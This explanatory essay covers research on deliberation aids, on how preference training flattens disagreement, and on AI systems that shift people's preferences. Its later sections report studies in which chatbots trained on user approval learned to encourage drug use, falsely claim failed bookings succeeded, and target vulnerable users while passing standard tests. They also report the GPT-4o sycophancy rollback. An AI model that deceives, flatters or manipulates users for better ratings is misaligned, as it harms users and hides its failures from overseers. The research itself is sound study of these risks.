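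A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes someone think before going on, such as writing down an answer before seeing the machine's. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that such steps reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. But users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, and too much disruption can lower performance. The effect is also unreliable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. Three different forcing steps all failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the most help.

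Waiting by itself seems to do very little. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's answers. The length of the wait did not measurably change how they used the chatbot, but they rated the answers as less thoughtful after 2 seconds than after 9 or 20, although the same model wrote them all. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, only five described using the time productively, for example to plan their next question. An office that added waiting time for show might likewise gain more respect for its decisions without improving them.

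Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate the effect of thinking from that of waiting. Their 398 participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week and then, without AI, judged eight short AI-written passages, half of which contained an error. One group had an ordinary chatbot while writing. A second had a chatbot that acted as a tutor and wrote text for them only once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. For a third group, the chatbot unlocked at the times recorded for people in the second group, regardless of what the writer had done. Sixteen people in the third group still had an empty page when the chatbot unlocked.

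The groups judged the passages about equally well, with 62 to 66 per cent correct. Judging took 17.4 minutes for the people who had to think first, 20.3 for those who only waited and 22.2 for those with the ordinary chatbot. The people who had to think first had spent longer on their essays, though, and total time did not differ significantly. So having to think first moved effort to an earlier stage and made the later checking faster, but not more accurate. The comparison with waiting is weaker than it looks, because Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group separately and a timer fault kept 14 of its 94 members locked out.

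Slowing people down can also do harm. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents, some relevant and trustworthy and some not, and asked them to write a reasoned decision on a local problem. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none. The essay scores mainly reflect the number of valid arguments.

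| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had to begin alone and got the chatbot late did significantly worse than those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes, the people who got it late did better. The overall dependence on time is statistically significant, but none of the individual differences between the 30-minute scores is, so the evidence that early access harms unhurried people is weaker than the evidence that late access harms hurried ones. Among people with 30 minutes, those who never used the chatbot made about as many arguments as those who got it at the end, but argued more one-sidedly.

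People also respond differently to obstacles. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a small study of designers working with AI, found that one designer made the added friction part of how they worked, while another rejected all of it. Without the friction, the second designer had copied the AI's output word for word, which is the behaviour the friction was meant to prevent.

Outside the laboratory, people seem to make more effort when more is at stake. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using an AI system to label them. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for those with the highest stakes. About half contained friction, meaning misunderstandings and errors rather than deliberate pauses. The friction that led to clarification or learning occurred mostly in unusual, high-stakes work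 such as drafting legal documents. The study was observational, so it cannot show that friction improved the work. Its findings do fit the permit calculation, in which most applications gain nothing from a long objection period and most of the benefit comes from the fifth that are risky.

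## Variation in human judgement treated as noise in training

People often still disagree after deliberating, and a developer who trains a chatbot on their judgements has to decide how to handle the disagreement. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the chatbot to maximise the score from a single reward model. Even if that model is accurate, the method can remove most of the variation between people's judgements.

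### One score for many people

The standard reward model gives each answer a score, u, and assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. It depends only on the gap between the two scores, predicting an even split when they are equal and about 73 to 27 when the gap is 1. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted splits fit the recorded comparisons as closely as possible.

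The formula treats a 60–40 split as noise, as if everyone shared the same scores and picked the better answer 60% of the time. But the split could also occur if 60% of people always picked one answer and 40% always picked the other. Once the developer removes people's names from the data, the two cases look the same and produce the same scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the comparison.

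Many datasets lose the disagreement even earlier. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per comparison or merge several people's choices into a single label. If that label is the majority's choice, a 60–40 split is recorded as 100–0.

With three answers, the reward model may not favour the one that most people prefer. Suppose that 60 of 100 people rank A over B over C, and the other 40 rank B over C over A. Borda scoring, a voting rule, gives an answer 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for last. B therefore gets 140 points and A gets 120, although 60 people rank A first.

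| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on comparisons of random pairs ranks answers in the same order as Borda scoring, if it has unlimited data and can fit any set of scores. In this example, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A, which predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

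B is a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. But few developers intend to use a Borda count, and its result is easily changed. If nobody had been shown C, which is no one's favourite, A would have won 60–40. If the developer had first replaced the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, A would have beaten both rivals. And if the 60 had falsely ranked B last, A would have won with 120 points, against 100 for C and 80 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

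Comparisons also leave out how much each person has at stake. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are too well off to need information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users, who find it a nuisance, and 50 to the other 20%. Giving it brings an average benefit of 9.2, but 80% vote against it. If it were worth only 2 to the poorer students, the average would be −0.4 and the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The reward model does recover it when the variation around each answer's average is independent and follows the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, as ordinary noise might, but it fails when a few people care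 far more than the rest.

### From 60–40 to 98–2

With only two answers, the formula can fit a 60–40 split exactly. The score gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so the reward model still contains the split. Most of the loss comes in the next step, when the developer optimises the chatbot for reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a weight w multiplied by the KL divergence. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the best policy under this objective, which satisfies

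odds of answering A = reference model's odds × e^(gap/w)

If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the results are as follows.

| Penalty weight w | Odds of A | Share of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60 to 40 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69 to 31 |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98 to 2 |
| 0 (no penalty) | No limit | 100 to 0 |

The chatbot loses 0.41 of reward each time it gives B instead of A. The minority's answer is therefore an obstacle, even though the reward model represents the split correctly. Smaller majorities grow in the same way. At a weight of 0.1, a 51–49 split becomes 60–40, and at 0.01 it becomes 98–2.

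Even a weight of 1 preserves the split only if the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. If it gives A one time in five, the trained chatbot gives A 27% of the time, even though 60% of people prefer A. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model in their experiments usually gave one of two sampled answers a much higher probability than the other, perhaps because an answer's probability falls as it gets longer. They use the term *preference collapse* for cases where a minority preference virtually disappears.

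Whether 98–2 is a bad result depends on the question. If the 40 people in the minority are wrong about the dose of a medicine, 100–0 would be better. Even on a matter of taste, a chatbot that copies the split by picking A at random 60% of the time gives users the answer they prefer in only 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²), whereas one that always answers A does so in 60%. Copying the split is worthwhile if variety itself matters, for example because thousands of people will act on the same advice. Otherwise, it would help more to find out which answer each user wants. That could raise the figure to 100%, but only if the chatbot can still give the minority's answer when someone asks for it.

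In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of three language models on everyday decisions that divide people along six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, always rewarding the same side. Under the simplest training method, the favoured side became the default on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With more training, the models stopped answering from the other side even when the prompt described that view and told them to follow it. A weaker penalty made this loss worse.

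The models usually failed because they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and rarely because they refused. Dierking and colleagues then gave one model a little extra training in identifying the views. Its success at identifying and following them rose from near zero to over 90%, and its default hardly changed. This suggests that a developer can keep a firm default without losing the model's ability to follow other views. But the extra training used prompts much like those in the test, and the original training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial chatbots are trained on mixed objectives.

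### How much variation training removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They collected 16 answers to each question in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The two main finished versions kept 38% and 34% of the original model's diversity. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested subjects, the version trained to reason step by step kept 22%.

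Little of this narrowing came from averaging people's votes. The reasoning version lost 62% of its diversity in the first stage, when it learned to imitate answers written by two other models, and 4 points more when it trained on comparisons. The other version lost 38% from imitation and 23 points more from comparisons. Some of the narrowing was an improvement, because wrong answers disappeared. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone. In story writing the models lost 63% of their diversity, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time.

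Narrowing is not inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the data they should match, and that further training on examples can correct both too little and too much variation.

A model's answers can vary a good deal between samples and still miss most of the variation between people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. The answers leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, they all leaned secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. Part of that gap is probably due to chance, since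 each person saw only 20 of the 60 requests, and about 14 of those concerned these values. An average over so few choices varies even among people with identical views.

The uniformity of the models' answers also limits what a reward model can learn, because people can't choose an answer they aren't shown. When the models wrote four answers to a request in the ordinary way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Comparisons collected this way from one model were more useful for learning people's differing preferences than ordinary answers from 21 models.

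*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what happens when the majority decides the label. It uses HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In the test set, 405 of the 950 contested posts divided people only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. A classifier trained on majority labels correctly labelled 80% of the posts that people agreed on but only 58% of the contested ones. When it was wrong about a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was still 71%. Any classifier would score lower on contested posts, because they have no agreed right answer. The misplaced confidence is more worrying, because a moderator who relied on it would not know which posts to check.

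A smaller study suggests that people often accept several answers to the same question. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 questions, with three people per question. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority, so picking a single winner would discard at least one of them. However, participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce a similar figure, about 80%. Their written reasons are better evidence. For example, the date of Malaysia's independence can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

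### Keeping the differences, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to train on *soft labels*, which record the split in votes instead of the majority label, so that two votes to one becomes 0.67 and 0.33. Muhumuza and colleagues tried this and found no significant improvement on contested posts. They also gave the classifier a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the results. It became less confident when wrong, but its accuracy on contested posts fell from 58% to 55%, perhaps because averaging merged the annotators' views again. Soft labels prevent the jump from 60–40 to 100–0 in the data, but not the later jump to 98–2, which started from an accurate split.

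Xiao and colleagues address that later jump by replacing most of the penalty with a reward for variety, so that the ideal policy matches the reward model's split. In tests on two small models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%, but in one setting it also nearly doubled the length of the answers. Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer set a target mix of views and penalise departures from it. They prove that this changes how often each view appears but not which answers the chatbot gives within a view. So far they have tested the method in only two settings, with one small model. Someone also has to decide which questions should have a mix of views and what the mix should be, and the raters' split would be a bad choice for a question of fact.

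*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with several, each with a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one answer equals the share of people who prefer it. In the example with three answers, a model that ranks A over B over C with weight 0.6 and one that ranks B over C over A with weight 0.4 achieve this exactly. The developer trains a chatbot for each reward model and can then show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick a chatbot at random according to the weights.

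Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. If the reward models matched 25 people drawn at random, the typical error in a predicted share would be at most 10 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many reward models, each with its own trained chatbot. Halpern and colleagues also show how to drop reward models that disagree sharply with most people while losing little accuracy. This protects users from extreme views, but because the test measures only disagreement, it could also remove harmless views that few people hold.

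Their method does not require a record of who made each comparison. This makes it easy to apply to existing data, but anonymous comparisons can't always show which answer is the natural compromise. Suppose half the people rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B. The natural compromise is B in the first case and A in the second, but the anonymous comparisons are identical. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers publish each annotator's choices separately, which would help if the same people compared enough of the same answers.

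Other methods protect groups directly. Xu and colleagues describe MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises for the worst-served group instead of the average. This can reduce the total benefit, by an amount that depends on the group's size. Suppose 99 people get a benefit of 2 from answer A and 1 from B, and one person gets 0 from A and 2 from B. Optimising for the worst-served person selects B and reduces the total benefit from 198 to 101. The developer also has to define the groups in advance. Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and small groups may supply too little data. In the permit office, the relevant group is the people who live beside the site. That group changes with every application and matches no demographic category.

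Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where people disagree. They trained it on comparisons by some people judging helpfulness and others judging harmlessness, then tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13% and made the model only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. However, this method would also lower the scores of answers that tell students about the Pell Grant, because students disagree about those answers.

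Some cases need a single decision, as when an office must grant or refuse a permit. Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts that issue one ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. That doesn't change the result, but the losing side can see that somebody heard its reasons and can use them in an appeal.

### Whether there was a preference to record

All these methods assume that the recorded choices reflect preferences worth keeping. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many do not. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, another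 annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 reflected no preference, 14 a preference formed on the spot, 4 a failure of the task and 1 a real but unsettled view. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common such ratings are overall. Most judgements were fairly stable when people in PluriHarms rated two versions of the same request, with 71% of the pairs of ratings within 15 points and 17% more than 30 apart.

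Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They take this as evidence that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too permissive. The difference may partly be an effect of the scale, since someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing or discounting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

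Other research finds good reasons behind much of the disagreement between people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sources of disagreement into ten categories and traces most of it to causes such as vague tasks and different tastes in style. Xu and colleagues cite this work as showing that more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets contain disagreement, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. This is compatible with Ghafouri's results, because one person's answers can be inconsistent while two people also differ for good reasons.

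Asking the same people again helps to separate the two. Suppose 100 people split 60–40. If they all have settled views, all 100 will repeat their answer. If each of them answers at random with a 60% chance of choosing A, only about 52 will. If 76 repeat it, the result fits a group in which half have settled views and half are guessing. The 60–40 split is the same in all three cases. (People who remember their first answer may repeat it for that reason, so the second question should come some time later.)

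Repetition cannot identify every cause, but other checks help.

| Reason for the disagreement | What further questions would tend to show | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone misread the answer or slipped | The person corrects the choice on a second look | Clearer instructions and a second check |
| Someone has no preference | The choice changes without any pattern | Allow "no opinion" and give the choice little weight |
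| Someone formed a view on the spot | The choice changes with the wording | Neutral wording and time to think |
| People understand the criterion differently | Choices are stable, but definitions differ | Say what "helpful" or "harmful" means |
| People have different values | Choices are stable, and people weigh the same facts differently | Keep the difference |

Muhumuza and colleagues could partly test for misreading, because the HateXplain annotators had highlighted the words that led to their label. On posts that some annotators labelled hateful and others offensive, pairs who disagreed on the label had about as many highlighted words in common as pairs who agreed. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. This is evidence against careless reading, but it does not show whether the annotators had different values or only different definitions of hatred. Consistency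 checks do not settle that either because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every check.

Views formed on the spot are the hardest to handle, because an unstable answer may come from someone who has not finished thinking. The resident who has no opinion about new flats in January and a firm one in March would fail a repeat test, yet her second answer is better informed. If a developer discards her answers as unreliable, the remaining data will favour people who had already made up their minds. Giving annotators more time and information would be fairer but slower, and showing them persuasive material could change their views instead of helping them form their own. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest starting with a small set of repeated questions. Repeating one comparison in twenty would add about 5% to the judgements a developer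 has to collect, and would show how much of a 60–40 split is likely to last.

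## Changing people so that they object less

Averaging people's judgements misrepresents the people but does not change them. A system scored on people's reactions can also raise its score by changing the people themselves. A neighbour may rate a permit decision higher because it suits her better or because she has come to expect less, and the office sees the same number in both cases.

Suppose the permit office scores its system by how one neighbour rates its decisions, out of 10, over two years. In the first year, the builder next door wants a porch. The system can send the neighbour a plain letter about it, or one hinting that people who object are holding the town back. The hint annoys her, so she rates that year's decision 4 instead of 6, but she also comes to believe it. In the second year, the builder wants a tall extension that will block her light. She would rate that permit 3 after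 the plain letter, but after the hint she feels ashamed to complain and rates it 8. Without the hint, the office could have got that 8 only by making the builder lower the wall.

| Whose standards judge the two years | Plain letter | Letter with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the time of each decision | 6 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Hers before either letter | 6 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Hers at the end | 6 + 3 = 9 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

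The last row assumes that, after absorbing the hint, she would also give the first year an 8 in hindsight. A system that adds up the ratings as they arrive will send the hint, because it loses 2 points now and gains 5 later. A system that counts only the first rating will send the plain letter.

### Which preferences should judge the outcome

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual mathematical model of a decision-making system, one fixed reward function scores every step. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function. The designer must therefore choose which θ's reward function to use at each step. If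 no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, they call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

In their main example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100, but it also turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, its total is zero after two steps and positive from the third onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the changed person would give higher rewards on average in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person.

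They compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose standards score each step | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Changing people now to earn higher scores later |
| Final | The person's at the end | Any influence that the person ends up approving |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Holding people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Influence those standards favour, even if the person comes to dislike the result |
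| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, with no influence on them allowed | Often only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at that step, with later steps ignored | Influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | Those of a version of the person that the designer considers correct | Whatever that version favours |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Often only inaction |

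Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to the real-time objective. Standard chatbot training resembles the final objective, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

The initial objective can be harmful even though it gives no credit for changing anyone's standards. A therapy chatbot that used it would keep encouraging any unhealthy thoughts a patient endorsed on the first day. The objective can also lead a system to change people by accident. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that kept pursuing his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

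The veto in the last row would block the hint, because the neighbour who has not yet read it prefers the plain letter. It would also block changes that most people would welcome. Suppose a resident opposes new flats until the system introduces her to a family with nowhere to live, and she then supports them. The flats are still a loss by her original standards, so her earlier self vetoes the introduction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be useful. They already assume that the designer knows every θ and how it changes, so better data about people would not remove the difficulty.

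### How a long horizon can return

In the example of the two letters, a designer could protect the neighbour by making the system ignore later ratings. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this protection is easy to lose by accident. They consider a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. In the second case the system changes the distribution of its own inputs, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. Some such shifts are welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

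They built a small test in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs 0.5 immediately and adds 1 to the next step's reward. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. They set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should have defected, and with ordinary training it did.

They then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, although the rewards had not changed. An agent that cooperated a moment ago has a higher score now, so the selection step copies it, even though no agent was trained to look ahead. Q-learning, a standard learning method, kept cooperating in three of five runs without any selection step.

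Krueger and colleagues largely prevented this by moving the agents between copies of the test, so that one agent's cooperation benefited another. The same remedy did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training made readers' interests change faster and further. They had built the simulation so that showing an article always increased interest in its topic. The result therefore shows that selection can amplify such a change, but gives no evidence that real news feeds cause one.

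The permit office could make this mistake with ordinary software. If it trained several versions of its letter-writing system on immediate ratings alone, gave each version its own neighbourhood, and kept the one with the best ratings after two years, it would keep the version that happened to use the hint.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when its reward is a thumbs-up. They trained a small, safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users that other language models simulated. There were four settings:

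- In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned it.
- In political discussions, users liked agreement.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation.

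Before this training, the model behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and leaving out the risks of choices users were considering. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed similar problems.

Only the advice setting works like the two letters, because there the chatbot influences what someone does and then gets better ratings. In the other settings, it mainly exploits wishes and blind spots users already have. Williams and colleagues call their advice setting unrealistic, so the experiment is better evidence of the chatbot gaming people's reactions than of it changing their preferences.

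They then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked at average behaviour would have found little wrong. Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, which means flattering people or agreeing with them to please them, showed no difference from the original model. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them.

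Two safeguards did not fully prevent the harm. Adding examples of safe behaviour hardly reduced it in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but improved the model's results on standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking service, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

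The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, so the results cannot show how many real users give such feedback. They do suggest that a small minority of users would be enough.

In a related failure in April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update and explained why in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

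Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to launch. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the withdrawal, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Willison's blog post, also called *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission in that post that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

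This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. It also does not show that the model changed anyone's standards, since many people may have liked being agreed with all along. The clearest lesson is about how OpenAI made the decision. The testers had noticed something that the measures did not detect, and the company overruled them because users approved.

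### How persuasive current systems are

To reduce objections by persuasion, a system must be good at persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that current models are. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

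Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

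Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments. If so, the systems persuaded people partly by limiting their deliberation. But opinions formed with less thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effect faded no faster than that of human persuaders.

Both effects faded a great deal. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This would be reassuring for an election campaign that ends months after the conversation, but it offers little protection to a neighbour if the office closes her case after a week without objections.

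The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade, so the experiments measure the systems' ability to persuade and give no evidence that a system would use it unasked. They support premise 3 of the general argument, that the system has options that reduce deliberation. The participants were also paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes in the first experiment, and few people would give a permit office that much attention.

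### Whether recommenders make people predictable

Recommender systems are already in wide use. In his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a recommender trained to maximise clicks will change users' preferences to make their clicks more predictable. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. Ashton and Franklin (2022) say that his account of recommenders was the origin of their paper, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*.

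The closest test of the claim is *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023). Rystrøm analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and found that a measure of how hard it is for users to change their preferences rose over the period. But the study included only users whose preferences had changed, and it had no comparison group without recommendations. Amazon's catalogue and customers also changed a great deal over the period.

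*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on Spotify in which personalised podcast recommendations made each listener's choices 11.5% less diverse on average. Diversity across all listeners together rose by 6%. A person with a narrower range is presumably easier to predict, but the experiment did not measure predictability, and the recommendations may only have helped people find what they already liked.

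Two studies of YouTube provide evidence against the idea that recommendations make people more partisan. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compared bots that copied real users' viewing with bots that switched to following recommendations alone. The bots that followed recommendations saw less partisan content, especially if they had started by copying a highly partisan user. Bots have no opinions to change, though, so the study could not measure how recommendations affect viewers. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested people on an imitation of the YouTube interface and found no detectable polarising effect from recommending more partisan videos. Its four experiments had nearly 9,000 participants, but the University of Pennsylvania reports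 that they watched for only 23 minutes on average, so the experiments are a weak test of whether recommendations change people gradually.

A longer experiment did find changes in opinion. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly gave users of the social network X either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved to the algorithmic feed used the platform more, and their opinions became more conservative. According to Nature Asia, they were also more likely to follow conservative activists, and moving people back to the chronological feed had little effect. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could therefore miss a change that has already happened, which may explain why an earlier study on Meta's platforms found no political effects.

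There is good evidence that a feed can change what people think, but Russell's specific claim remains unproven. The X experiment found a shift towards conservative opinions. It did not show that people's behaviour became more predictable, or that the algorithm gained engagement by changing their opinions.

### Changing a mind with good reasons

Changing someone's mind often helps them. A neighbour who explains where the rainwater goes in winter may turn a supporter of a plan into an opponent, and nobody would call that manipulation. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish removing a system's reward for changing people from rewarding it for keeping them the same. The latter would also discourage good arguments.

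We cannot tell from the pattern of rewards alone whether influence is desirable. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can retell an example like Bob's, with the same numbers, so that the influence seems desirable. For instance, a beginner who hates piano practice might score it −100, while the player he becomes scores it +100.

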